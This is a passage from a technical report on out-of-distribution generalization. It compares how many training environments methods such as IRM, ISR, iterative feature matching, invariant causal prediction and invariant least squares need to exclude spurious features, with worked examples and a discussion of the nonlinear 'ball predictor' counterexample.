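ISR-Cov can also fail when the distribution of an invariant feature shifts, as that of $X_1$ does in Example 1. Suppose a feature has mean $\pm 1$ and variance 1 given the label in one environment, and mean $\pm 2$ and variance 2 in the other. With equally common labels, the log-odds of the label are twice the feature in both environments, so IRM keeps it. ISR-Cov discards it because its variance changes, and instead keeps a spurious feature if the data contain one whose variance stays constant.

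### Methods that compare averages

Environments with equal spurious variances can still have different class averages. ISR-Mean, also from Wang and colleagues and described earlier, compares these averages and trains a classifier on the directions in which they do not vary. It needs $d_s + 1$ environments, about as many as IRM.

ISR-Mean still has two advantages over IRM. It requires only an eigenvalue calculation and a convex training problem, so it can't get stuck at a poor solution. It also succeeds with exactly $d_s + 1$ environments in some cases where IRM fails. In the earlier counterexample with one spurious dimension, where IRM selected a mixed feature, the class averages are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, with the invariant feature first. They differ only in the second, spurious coordinate, so ISR-Mean removes it and keeps the invariant feature.

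With 10 classes and 100 spurious dimensions, the multi-class version needs 11 environments instead of 101. This saving depends on the classes shifting differently. In the two-class Gaussian model, the class averages are mirror images, so the second class adds no new direction and the requirement stays at $d_s + 1$.

The condition that Wang and colleagues state for the multi-class theorem is too weak to ensure this. It requires the class averages to span the spurious dimensions, but the algorithm needs the *shifts* in those averages between environments to span them. Take two classes, two environments and two spurious features. One class has spurious averages $(1, 0)$ in the first environment and $(2, 0)$ in the second, and the other has $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The four averages span both dimensions, so according to the theorem two environments should suffice. But both classes shift by $(1,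 0)$. Within each class, the average of the second spurious feature is the same in both environments, so comparing averages cannot distinguish it from an invariant feature.

ISR-Regression compares the average of all inputs across environments without using the target, and it again needs $d_s + 1$ environments. It assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution everywhere and that the averages of the spurious features shift. In Example 1, every variable averages zero in both environments, so the method has no shift to detect, although IRM needs only those two environments.

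The regression model is also so favourable that ordinary training (ERM) does better. As written, the target is an exact linear function of the invariant features, with no noise, and the spurious features are $z_e = W_e z_c + b_e$, where $W_e$ and $b_e$ vary by environment. A regression on the pooled data can reach zero error, which requires exact predictions in every environment. If it puts weights $v$ on the spurious features, exact predictions in two environments require $v^\top W_1 = v^\top W_2$. The model assumes no more spurious dimensions than invariant ones, so for typical matrices this forces $v = 0$. ERM therefore finds the optimal invariant predictor from two environments, however many spurious dimensions there are.

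### Matching features in rounds

Distribution-matching methods that practitioners use, such as CORAL (correlation alignment), make a weaker comparison than ISR-Cov. They require the features the model keeps to have the same covariance in every environment, but they ignore how those features covary with the discarded ones. This weaker comparison is easier to add to neural network training, but it excludes fewer spurious features.

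Suppose two spurious features have variances 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in another. Their sum, scaled by $1/\sqrt{2}$, has variance 1.5 in both, so matching does not exclude it, even though it would exclude either feature alone. Subtraction excludes the sum because its covariance with each feature differs between the environments.

Iterative feature matching, the main algorithm of Chen and colleagues, deals with such combinations by splitting the environments into separate groups and using a new group in each round:

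1. Start with all $d$ input dimensions and the first group of environments.
2. Find the largest set of perpendicular directions in which the projected inputs, given the label, have the same covariance throughout the group.
3. Discard everything outside those directions and repeat with the next group, until only as many dimensions remain as there are invariant features.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on what is left, using all environments.

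Choosing the largest possible set of matching directions in each round keeps the invariant features. These features always match across environments, so if a projection left one out, the algorithm could add a direction and get a larger set.

The new environments matter because the algorithm chose its projection to agree with the old ones. The scaled sum in the example will pass any further check on the two environments that produced it. If the two features have variances 1 and 3 in one new environment and 2 and 5 in another, the scaled sum has variance 2 in the first and 3.5 in the second, so the algorithm drops it.

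Counting equations and unknowns shows why this needs fewer environments than a single search over all of them, even though that search must also satisfy every environment. Choosing $k$ directions out of $n$ spurious dimensions leaves $k(n-k)$ free parameters, and each environment after the first imposes $k(k+1)/2$ equations, one for each distinct entry of the covariance matrix. Ruling out every single spurious direction among 100 in one search takes about 100 environments, since one direction has 99 free parameters and each further environment imposes only one equation. Ruling out large sets of directions takes far fewer. With three environments, $k$ directions must satisfy $k(k+1)$ equations, which for typical covariances have no solution once $k$ reaches 50, so at most 49 spurious dimensions survive.

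The algorithm then searches only within the dimensions it kept. The second round uses three new environments and leaves at most 24 spurious dimensions, and later rounds leave at most 11, 5, 2 and 0. By this count, six rounds (18 environments) remove 100 spurious dimensions, and nine rounds (27 environments) remove 1,000. Some direction among the original 100 dimensions may well match in all 18 environments, but it is unlikely to lie within the subspace that the first round kept.

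Chen and colleagues prove a version of this argument in a Gaussian model where the spurious covariance of each environment is

$$\Sigma_e = \overline{\Sigma}_e + G_e G_e^\top$$

An adversary may choose the matrix $\overline{\Sigma}_e$, within a bound on its size, but each environment then receives an independent random term, with the entries of $G_e$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. This approach, called smoothed analysis, rules out failures that depend on an exact coincidence between environments. Under this assumption, iterative feature matching finds the optimal invariant predictor in $O(\log d_s)$ rounds, except with a probability that falls exponentially in $d_s$.

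The paper also gives the total number of environments as $O(\log d_s)$. But the supporting lemma requires a number of environments per round that grows with $\log d_s$, a factor that the theorem's notation hides, so the total in the proof is closer to $(\log d_s)^2$. The proof needs more environments per round than the simple count because it shows that spurious covariances differ by a definite margin, whereas the count only excludes exact agreement. Either total grows far more slowly than $d_s$, but the constants are unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give the number of environments needed for a particular problem.

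The random term is also large, adding about $d_s$ to the variance of every spurious feature. With 100 spurious dimensions, the added variance averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14 across environments, and is drawn independently for each environment. The variance along every spurious direction therefore changes in every environment. This would not happen with a simulator that varies a single setting, or with a group of hospitals that all bought the same scanner. The algorithm must also be given the number of invariant dimensions in advance, and the theorem assumes that it finds the largest matching projection exactly.

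### ERM and IRM on the same data

Random covariances may make the problem easier for every method. Chen and colleagues prove two results meant to show that ERM and IRM still need a linear number of environments, but neither result, as stated, fully establishes this.

Their result on ERM concerns test environments where the spurious means have flipped sign. Suppose the invariant features alone allow at most 69.1% accuracy, which corresponds to a separation of 0.5 between the class mean and the decision boundary, in units of the noise. If the spurious noise is at least as large as the invariant noise, any linear classifier with at least 84.1% accuracy in every training environment will be wrong at least half the time after the flip. Accuracy of 84.1% requires a separation of 1. The invariant features contribute at most 0.5, so the spurious features contribute at least 0.5, and reversing the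 spurious contribution cancels or outweighs the invariant one.

The theorem is stated for $E \le d_s$, but its proof never uses that condition. The theorem would apply to any number of environments if a classifier reached the required accuracy in all of them. More environments help only by making such a classifier harder to find. The result shows that ERM fails when spurious features are strong enough, but it doesn't by itself give a minimum number of environments.

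The result about intersecting ellipsoids in the previous section implies that when $E \le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some purely spurious feature has the same optimal coefficient in every training environment and so satisfies the IRM constraint. Chen and colleagues conclude only that IRM can prefer this feature if it separates the classes better than the invariant features do. The argument of Rosenfeld and colleagues gives a stronger conclusion. Because the spurious and invariant features are independent given the label, adding the spurious feature to all the invariant ones still satisfies the constraint, and it lowers the training risk. The best solution to the IRM objective therefore uses spurious information whenever $E \le d_s$. With enough dimensions, iterative feature matching succeeds on the same data with far fewer environments, so the linear requirement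 comes from the IRM objective, not from a lack of information in the data.

### When the invariant features determine the label

The methods so far need fewer environments because they assume that spurious features vary a great deal between environments. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) studies classification problems where the assumption about how much the invariant features reveal about the label matters more.

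Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once those features are known. They argue that most image datasets labelled by people are like this, because an annotator labels a photo of an animal by looking at the animal, not the grass around it. In the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the invariant features are only partially informative, because a spurious feature improves the prediction even once those are known.

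Their simplest example has one invariant bit, such as the shape of the animal, and one spurious bit, such as the background. The label equals the shape bit, and the background bit matches it in more than half of the cases, at a rate that varies by environment. Consider a classifier that gives the shape a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0.5, and predicts "cow" when the total exceeds 0.75. It is correct for all four combinations of the two bits, so it has zero error in every training environment and satisfies the IRM constraint when risk is measured by error rate. Even infinitely many environments of this kind would not rule it out. But if the green is much more intense in a new environment, giving a background value of 3, the classifier labels every animal there a cow.

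An information bottleneck, which limits how much information the model's features may carry, can exclude this classifier. Wang and colleagues describe its practical form as a penalty on the variance of those features. If the background agrees with the shape in 90% of cases and the two shapes are equally common, a score based on shape alone takes two values and carries 1 bit of information. A score that also gives some weight to the background, while still classifying all four combinations of shape and background correctly, takes four values and carries about 1.47 bits. The classifier that ignores the background therefore carries the least information of all those with zero error.

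One environment is enough here because only the shape predicts the label perfectly. The Gaussian model needs at least two because its invariant and spurious features have the same kind of noisy relation to the label, so a learner cannot distinguish them using one environment. If the background always matched the shape, the two scores would be equally informative and the bottleneck would not help.

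For problems like this, Ahuja and colleagues state conditions on which feature values the training data covers. Support overlap means that every value a feature can take in a new environment already occurs in some training environment, though perhaps much less often. If the training pictures show animals only on grass and sand, pictures from a new country satisfy support overlap for the spurious features when they have the same two backgrounds, but not when the animals stand on snow. The table gives their results for linear models. The classification results all assume support overlap for the invariant features, while the regression results require no overlap.

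| Task | Invariant features are | Overlap in spurious features | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | fully informative | yes | works | works | works | works |
| Classification | fully informative | no | fails | fails | works | works |
| Classification | partially informative | yes | fails | works | fails | works |
| Classification | partially informative | no | fails | fails | fails | works |
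| Regression | fully informative | not required | works | works | works | works |
| Regression | partially informative | not required | fails | works | fails | works |

When the features are fully informative and there is overlap in both the invariant and the spurious features, the guarantee for ERM and IRM in classification requires no minimum number of environments. It requires both kinds of features to be bounded and the invariant features to leave a gap between the two classes. A single environment could meet all these conditions if it contained the full range of values, while a set of twenty environments could still fail to meet them.

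The number of environments matters again when the invariant features are only partially informative. For IRM in linear regression, Ahuja and colleagues cite the 2019 theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues with the condition that there are more than $2d$ environments, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The original condition is more than $d - r + d/r$ environments, where $r$ is the rank of the featurizer. This expression is largest at $r = 1$, where it equals $2d - 1$, so the $2d$ version covers every rank and the user doesn't need to know $r$. With $d = 110$ and $r = 10$, 112 environments meet the original condition, while the $2d$ version calls for at least 221. For classification in the Gaussian model, the linear threshold for IRM still applies.

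Without support overlap for the invariant features, no number of environments is enough in the classification model. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the training values of the invariant features are bounded and leave a gap between the classes, every deterministic algorithm fails in some possible environment. More than one boundary fits in the gap and classifies all the training data equally well. They disagree about some points outside the training range, and a new environment can consist of only those points. Even a learner that had removed every spurious feature would have to guess which boundary is correct.

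## How does the number change when the candidate features are measured or can be changed one at a time?

IRM needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions because it can tune the weights of a sum until the sum looks invariant. A method has less freedom if each candidate feature is a separate measured variable, such as blood pressure or the activity of one gene, and the method can only keep or drop it. In an earlier example, two spurious features had means $(1, 0)$ and variance 1 in one environment, and means $(0, 1)$ and variance 2 in the other. IRM could keep a weighted sum of them. If a method keeps both as separate variables, their best coefficients are 2 and 0 in one environment and 0 and 1 in the other, so the pair is not invariant. Neither feature is invariant alone. Two environments are therefore enough to exclude both features, whereas IRM needs three or four.

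When the variables are measured, the number of environments need not grow with $d_s$, and which variables the environments change matters more. This is because $d$ variables have only $2^d$ subsets. If the environments change every spurious variable freely, a subset containing one of them has the same coefficients in every environment only by coincidence. Each such coincidence has probability zero, and there are finitely many, so the probability that any occurs is also zero. The weights of a sum, in contrast, can take a continuum of values, and some of those values can make the coefficients agree across environments.

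### Testing every subset

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced the method now known as invariant causal prediction. For every subset of the measured variables, including the empty one, the method regresses the target on that subset and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the regression's errors) are the same in every environment. It then returns the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass.

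One version of the test fits the regression to all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. The test repeats this for each environment and divides the significance level by the number of environments, $E$, to account for the repeated checks. With ten environments and an overall level of 5%, each check uses a 0.5% level.

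The method assumes that the target is a linear function of some subset of the variables plus noise, and that the noise is independent of this subset and has the same distribution in every environment. The direct causes of the target satisfy this assumption if the environments come from interventions on variables other than the target and no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes. An intervention here is any outside change to how a variable's values are generated. The researcher doesn't have to know which variables an intervention changed.

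At a 5% level, the returned set contains only direct causes with probability at least 95%, however few environments there are. This is because the set of direct causes passes the test with probability at least 95%, and when it does, intersecting it with the other passing sets cannot add variables. With too few environments, the method therefore returns too few variables, or none. In a single environment the empty subset always passes, so the result is empty. This failure is safer than that of IRM, which returns a predictor that uses spurious features when the number of environments is below its threshold, but an empty set is not useful for prediction.

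The guarantee also depends on the noise assumption. In Example 1, the noise in $Y$ has a different variance in each environment, and so do the residuals of the regression on $X_1$. Invariant causal prediction therefore rejects every subset, including $X_1$, whereas IRM keeps $X_1$.

Peters and colleagues also allow a researcher to make environments by splitting one dataset, as long as the splitting variable is not an effect of the target. For example, a hospital could split its records by date of admission if the target is a later outcome. The guarantee against false causes still holds after such a split, but Peters and colleagues do not establish how many true causes the split would reveal.

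### One intervention per variable, or one for all of them

For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that the method finds all the direct causes, given unlimited data, under any of these conditions:

- For every variable other than the target, some environment sets that variable alone to a fixed value different from its usual mean.
- For every variable other than the target, some environment rescales or shifts the noise in that variable alone.
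- A single extra environment rescales or shifts the noise in all the variables other than the target at once, each by its own independent random amount.

With 110 measured variables, the first two conditions require 111 environments, including the undisturbed one, and the last requires two. One-at-a-time interventions must cover every candidate variable because the researcher does not know in advance which ones are spurious. Experiments on single variables can therefore need far more environments than one broad disturbance.

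The method can fail if the requirement about the mean is not met. Suppose that $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}$ and $C_2 = -C_1 + \text{noise}$, where $C_1$ and the noise in $C_2$ have mean zero and the same distribution. Setting $C_1$ to zero leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged, and so does setting $C_2$ to zero. The empty subset therefore passes in all three environments, and the method finds neither cause.

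These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and sometimes one intervention on one variable is enough. Let $C_1$ have variance 1, let $C_2 = C_1 + \text{noise}$, and let $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}$, with both noise variances equal to 1. An extra environment raises the noise variance of $C_2$ to 3. The coefficient of $C_2$ alone then falls from 1.5 to 1.25. The coefficient of $C_1$ alone stays at 2, but its residual variance rises from 2 to 4. The empty subset fails because the variance of $Y$ also changes. Only the pair keeps the same coefficients and residual variance in both environments, so the method recovers both causes.

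Peters and colleagues prove a general version for models with generic parameters. The intervention must be on a direct cause that all the other direct causes influence and that influences none of them. If $C_1$ did not influence $C_2$ in the example, $C_2$ alone would have a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 2 in both environments. $C_2$ alone would therefore pass, and the intersection would no longer include $C_1$.

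### Keeping the most predictive invariant subset

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, replace the intersection with a single objective:

$$\min_\beta\ \sum_e \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0}\ \sum_e \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)\,X_j^e\big]\Big)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second penalizes correlation in any environment between the errors and a variable that the predictor uses. This penalty is zero exactly when $\beta$ is the least-squares solution for its own variables in every environment. With a large enough $\gamma$ and unlimited data, minimizing the sum therefore selects the most predictive subset with invariant coefficients. The method allows the residual distribution to change, so it can handle Example 1, where it selects $X_1$ once $\gamma$ exceeds about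 158.

Which interventions are useful also depends on whether a method intersects subsets or chooses the most predictive one. Fan and colleagues give a two-variable model with the same causal order as Example 1. $X_1$ has variance 0.5, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 0.5, and $X_2$ is $sY$ plus noise of variance 1. The table shows the effect of adding a second environment to one with $s = 1$. The results follow from the regression formulas, assuming unlimited data.

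| Change in the added environment | Subsets that pass the test of Peters and colleagues | Their intersection | Most predictive subset with invariant coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of $X_1$ rises to 1.5 | $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
| $s$ rises to 3 | empty set and $\{X_1\}$ | none | $X_1$ |
| Both changes at once | $\{X_1\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |

One environment that disturbs both the cause and the effect is enough for either method. Invariant causal prediction needs the cause to be disturbed, because otherwise $Y$ never changes and there is no change to explain. The least-squares method relies on a disturbance to the effect, $X_2$, which would otherwise be a stable and useful predictor.

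The identification condition of Fan and colleagues is the general form of this requirement. A variable is spurious here if its average correlation with the noise in $Y$ across the environments is not zero. For every subset that contains a spurious variable, the best coefficients must differ between at least two environments. The condition sets no minimum number of environments beyond two. Fan and colleagues describe it as weaker than what invariant causal prediction requires, and the middle row of the table supports this. In the top row, however, the intersection finds the direct cause and their objective does not, so neither requirement implies the other.

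Two environments can still, by coincidence, fail to exclude $X_2$. If $s$ is $\tfrac12$ in one environment and 2 in the other, the coefficient of $X_2$ alone is 0.4 in both. Its squared errors, 0.8 and 0.2, sum to 1, as do the two errors of 0.5 for $X_1$, so the two features tie on the objective. Any small change in either value of $s$ breaks the tie.

### Which effects of the target have to change

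*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to nonlinear regression. The method trains one neural network as the predictor and, for each environment, a second network to find patterns in the predictor's errors. The second network can use only the variables that the predictor uses. If it finds a pattern, the predictor is not the best one for those variables in that environment, and the method penalizes the predictor. Nonlinearity does not by itself raise the number of environments needed here, because the method still chooses among a finite number of subsets of variables.

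Their main result on interventions describes which variables are selected when the environments change only some of them. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes or exact cancellations. The selected set then consists of the direct causes of the target, any direct effects that the interventions leave undisturbed, and the other causes of those effects. An effect counts as disturbed if an intervention changes it or another direct effect upstream of it.

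To leave only the direct causes, the interventions must therefore reach every direct effect of the target that has no other direct effect upstream. If the target has 100 spurious effects in a chain, each causing the next, changing the first one is enough. If all 100 are separate direct effects, the interventions must change every one of them, but they can do so in a single extra environment. Two environments are enough in both cases.

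Gu and colleagues call the selected variables "pragmatic direct causes" because the environments provide no evidence against the extra variables. They prove that the resulting predictor stays invariant if future interventions change only variables that training interventions changed. In the top row of the table, the selected predictor is $\tfrac23 X_1 + \tfrac13 X_2$, with a squared error of 0.33 in both environments. If a new environment changes $s$ to $-3$ and leaves $X_1$ as it was at the start, the error rises to 3, whereas $X_1$ alone has an error of 0.5 in all three environments.

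With finite data, the size of the changes matters as well. In the two-variable model, Fan and colleagues show that the necessary $\gamma$ grows roughly with the square of

$$\frac{|s_1 + s_2|}{|s_1 - s_2|}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the values of $s$ in the two environments. (This leaves aside pairs whose product is close to 1.) The top measures how strong the spurious relation is on average, and the bottom measures how much it varies. They apply the same reasoning informally to cows on grass and camels on sand. Shares of 90% and 60% in the two environments are easy to work with, and so are 51% and 53%, because a weak clue does little harm. Shares of 90% and 89% require a much larger $\gamma$ and more data. If the strength of the clue is twice the share minus one, the ratios are about 1.7, 2 and 79.

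Fan and colleagues also ran a simulation with two environments and 12 variables, of which three were direct causes and three were spurious. With 200 examples per environment, the squared error of their estimated coefficients averaged about 0.1, compared with about 4 for a regression on the pooled data. Invariant causal prediction missed direct causes even with 1,000 examples per environment. IRM and anchor regression, a method for shifts of limited strength, stayed close to the pooled regression, even though Fan and colleagues tuned both using the true coefficients. This is expected for IRM, because two environments are below its linear threshold for three spurious dimensions.

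### Enough environments, but too many subsets

Few environments are enough because the number of subsets is finite, but there can still be too many to check. With 110 variables there are about $1.3 \times 10^{33}$. Peters and colleagues suggest assuming a limit on the number of causes. If there are at most three, about 222,000 subsets remain, which a computer can check. They also suggest first discarding most variables with an ordinary regression method, which is safe only if it keeps the true causes. The algorithm that Fan and colleagues use to minimize their objective also has a running time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

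The hardness theorem mentioned at the start of the report shows that a better search algorithm can't avoid this much computation in general, unless P = NP. Gu and colleagues start from 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short logical conditions. They convert any such list into the covariances of two environments, so that each satisfying choice corresponds to one invariant subset. A fast method for finding invariant subsets would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

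Adding environments does not by itself remove this obstacle. The added environments could be copies of one of the original two, which would leave the answer unchanged, so the worst case is as hard with ten environments as with two. Larger differences between environments don't remove it either. Gu and colleagues show that the problem stays hard when every non-invariant subset varies by a wide margin.

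Gu and colleagues prove that no fast method is guaranteed to find even an approximate answer for invariant prediction, again unless P = NP. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant variables, fast methods often predict well even when they select some wrong variables. Invariant prediction is harder because a spurious variable biases the estimates however much data there is, whereas an irrelevant one adds only a little noise.

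These are worst-case results, and particular problems may be much easier. The neural method from 2024 replaces each keep-or-drop decision with a random switch that gradually sharpens during training, which makes it possible to use a form of gradient descent. It worked well in simulations but is not guaranteed to find the best solution. In the paper with the hardness theorem, Gu and colleagues instead propose a pooled regression that puts a larger penalty on variables whose inclusion makes predictions vary more between environments. One setting controls how much computation is used to calculate the penalties, and a small amount is enough if the relations among the variables have a simple structure. Another setting moves the result smoothly from ordinary pooled regression to the invariant predictor.

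### Interventions on hidden causes

The count rises again if the causal variables are hidden and the aim is to recover all of them. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) study observations that are a linear mixture of hidden variables, which also influence one another linearly. They prove that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover both the hidden causal model and the mixture. They also prove that if even one hidden variable has no intervention, some models cannot be distinguished from each other, however much data is collected.

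For example, suppose that two independent hidden variables, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, each have variance 1, and that the observations are $X_1 = Z_1$ and $X_2 = Z_2$. An intervention raises the variance of $Z_1$ to 4. In a rival model, $Z_1$ influences the second hidden variable, $Z_2' = Z_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1, and the observations are $X_1 = Z_1$ and $X_2 = Z_2' - Z_1$. $Z_1$ cancels out of $X_2$, so the two models predict the same data before and after the intervention.

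An experimenter can distinguish the two models by replacing the second hidden variable with fresh independent noise. $X_1$ and $X_2$ then remain uncorrelated under the original model, but under the rival model their covariance becomes $-1$ because $X_2$ still has $Z_1$ subtracted from it.

With 10 invariant and 100 spurious hidden variables, full recovery takes 110 interventions, slightly more than the 102 environments that IRM needs to remove the spurious ones. But predicting the target doesn't require full recovery. ISR-Cov, for example, can work with two environments because it doesn't need to separate the spurious variables from one another.

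## How can a nonlinear model pass every training environment and still use spurious features?

Most of the counts so far are for methods that form weighted sums of features or that keep or drop measured variables. A linear featurizer gives a spurious feature the same weight everywhere, so if the training environments force that weight to zero, it stays zero in every new environment. A nonlinear featurizer, such as a neural network, can ignore a feature in one region of the input space and use it in another. The training environments constrain it only where the training data lie, so it can pass all of them and still use spurious features elsewhere.

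Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would remove a degree of freedom in the nonlinear case too, but they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it almost always holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this idea is wrong for nonlinear models. In Theorem 6.1, they show that for any finite set of training environments, they can construct a predictor that looks invariant in those environments but relies on spurious features in environments far from them.

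### A ball around each training environment

The model is the same Gaussian one used for the linear threshold, except that the input can now be any one-to-one function of the invariant features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_e$. A flexible enough featurizer can therefore recover both. For simplicity, the spurious variance is assumed to be 1 in every environment.

In environment $e$, the spurious features of examples labelled $+1$ scatter around the mean $\mu_e$, and those of examples labelled $-1$ scatter around $-\mu_e$. In high dimensions, the distance from the mean hardly varies between examples. With $d_s = 100$, a typical example lies about 10 units from its mean, and more than 99% lie between 8 and 12 units away. A ball centred on each mean with a radius slightly over 12 therefore contains almost all the examples with that label.

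The construction picks a number $\epsilon > 1$ and puts a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$ around every $\mu_e$ and every $-\mu_e$. With $\epsilon = 2$ and $d_s = 100$ the radius is 14.1. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the region that the balls cover together. The featurizer is then

$$\Phi_\epsilon(x) = \begin{cases} (z_c,\ 0) & \text{if } z_e \text{ is in } \mathcal{B} \\ (z_c,\ z_e) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

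The classifier on top has one fixed set of weights. The invariant features get their optimal weights, and the spurious features get the weights that minimize the average training risk. Inside the balls, the spurious features are replaced by zeros, so their weights have no effect and the result is the optimal invariant predictor. Outside the balls, the classifier uses both kinds of features, as a classifier from ordinary training would. We call the whole model the ball predictor and the rule it follows outside the balls the ERM rule.

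### The theorem

Write $p_\epsilon = \exp\{-d_s \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\}$. For any $\epsilon > 1$ and any number $E$ of training environments, Theorem 6.1 makes four claims about the ball predictor:

1. Its gradient penalty, averaged over the training environments, is at most of order $p_\epsilon^2\,(c_\epsilon d_s + \overline{\|\mu\|^2})$. Here $c_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$, and $\overline{\|\mu\|^2}$ is the average squared length of the spurious means.
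2. It matches the optimal invariant predictor exactly on at least $1 - p_\epsilon$ of the training distribution, and the ERM rule on the rest.
3. Suppose that the spurious mean of a new environment is at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and every $-\mu_e$, for some $\delta > 0$. Then the ball predictor matches the ERM rule on at least $1 - q$ of the new environment, where $q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\, e^{-\delta^2}$.
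4. Suppose also that the new mean equals $-\sum_e \alpha_e \mu_e$ for some coefficients $\alpha_e$ that satisfy the inequality below. Then the error rate in the new environment exceeds $0.975 - q$.

$$\sum_e \alpha_e \|\mu_e\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2 + |\beta_0|/2 + \sigma_{\text{ERM}}}{1 - \gamma}$$

The left side measures how strongly the new environment reverses the training correlations. On the right, $\beta_0$ is the log-odds of the label before any features are seen, which is zero when the two labels are equally common, and $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of the ERM rule's score. The value of $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, comes from an extra assumption that the ERM rule works reasonably well in each training environment. Specifically, at each spurious mean, the spurious part of the ERM rule's score must be at least $1 - \gamma$ times what that environment's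 best rule would give. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider this assumption natural because people turn to IRM when they expect ERM to do well in training and fail later.

### Why the penalty misses it

With $d_s = 100$ and $\epsilon = 2$, at most $\exp(-12.5)$ of the training distribution, or about 4 examples in a million, lies outside the balls. The actual share for Gaussian noise is closer to one in 80 million.

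Inside the balls, the classifier is already optimal for the features it receives, so only the outside points contribute to the gradient with respect to its weights. Their contribution is proportional to their share of the data, and the penalty squares the gradient and therefore that share. If each spurious mean has squared length 200, the bounds in the proof give a penalty below $4 \times 10^{-8}$. (The proof treats the gradient for the invariant weights as exactly zero. The outside points contribute a little there too, but that term is also of order $p_\epsilon^2$ and doesn't change the conclusion.)

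The ball predictor can even score better than the optimal invariant predictor. Using spurious features outside the balls usually lowers the risk in proportion to the share of points there, while the penalty is proportional to the square of that share. As $d_s$ grows, the share shrinks exponentially, so for any fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ the reduction in risk eventually outweighs the penalty.

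For example, suppose there are ten training environments and one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. Each spurious mean is the sum of two parts of length 10, one shared by all ten environments and one unique to that environment, and all the parts are orthogonal. The ERM rule misclassifies almost no training examples, while the optimal invariant predictor misclassifies 15.9%. Replacing the invariant rule with the ERM rule outside the balls lowers the logistic loss there by about 0.36 per example. Even if as many as 4 in a million points fell outside the balls, the ball predictor would have the lower objective for every $\lambda$ up to about 36. With the actual share of outside points, it has the lower objective for every $\lambda$ up to at least 10,000.

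In practice, the two predictors may be impossible to tell apart. A training set of a million examples would probably contain no point outside the balls, so both predictors would have the same loss and penalty on it. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that distinguishing them takes a number of samples exponential in $d_s$.

Other invariance penalties also fail to detect the ball predictor's use of spurious features. Its error rate can differ between environments only because of points outside the balls, so the variance that risk extrapolation penalizes is at most $p_\epsilon^2/4$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$ here.

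### What happens in a new environment

With $E = 10$ and $\delta = 3$, the third claim applies when the new mean is at least $(1.41 + 3) \times 10 \approx 44$ units from every training mean and its mirror image. Then $q \approx 0.0005$, so the ball predictor follows the ERM rule on all but about 0.05% of test points.

This distance is far larger than necessary. To bound the chance that a test point falls in a ball, the proof uses the noise along the line from the new mean to the ball's centre. It uses a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d_s} = 10$ for that noise, but the correct value is 1. A direct calculation shows that about 16 units is enough for the same 0.05%.

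The difference matters because 44 units would be an extreme shift in the example, where the training means are 14.1 units apart. The mean of a new environment with its own unique part is also 14.1 units from each training mean. A typical point in that environment lies about $\sqrt{200 + 100} = 17.3$ units from the nearest ball's centre, beyond the radius of 14.1, and more than 99% of its points fall outside every ball. A new environment no more unusual than the training ones is therefore enough to switch the ball predictor to the ERM rule. The table gives approximate error rates for the example.

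| Environment | Optimal invariant predictor | ERM rule | Ball predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training environment | 15.9% | 0% | 15.9% |
| A training environment with its spurious mean exactly reversed | 15.9% | 100% | 15.9% |
| New environment, same shared part, new unique part | 15.9% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| New environment, shared part reversed, new unique part | 15.9% | 100% | over 99% |

The second row shows that a common test, which exactly reverses a training correlation, can miss the problem. The reversal moves the examples labelled $+1$ to $-\mu_e$, where there is already a ball, so the ball predictor passes. To expose the problem, a test must both reverse the correlation and move away from the training environments.

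The fourth claim also requires the new mean to be a combination of the training means. Suppose it is the average training mean, reversed and multiplied by six. It is then 53 units from the nearest ball's centre, which meets the distance condition. With $\gamma = 0.45$, the left side of the inequality is 1,200 and the right side is about 40, so the error rate is guaranteed to be at least 97.4%. A much weaker reversal would also satisfy the inequality, so the distance condition is harder to meet.

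### Would more environments help?

In the linear model, 102 environments are normally enough to remove 100 spurious dimensions. The ball predictor has no such threshold, because each added environment gets its own pair of balls. The share of training data outside the balls doesn't grow with $E$, and the distance in the third claim grows only with $\sqrt{\log E}$. Increasing $E$ from ten to a million raises that distance from 44 units to about 59 for a similar $q$.

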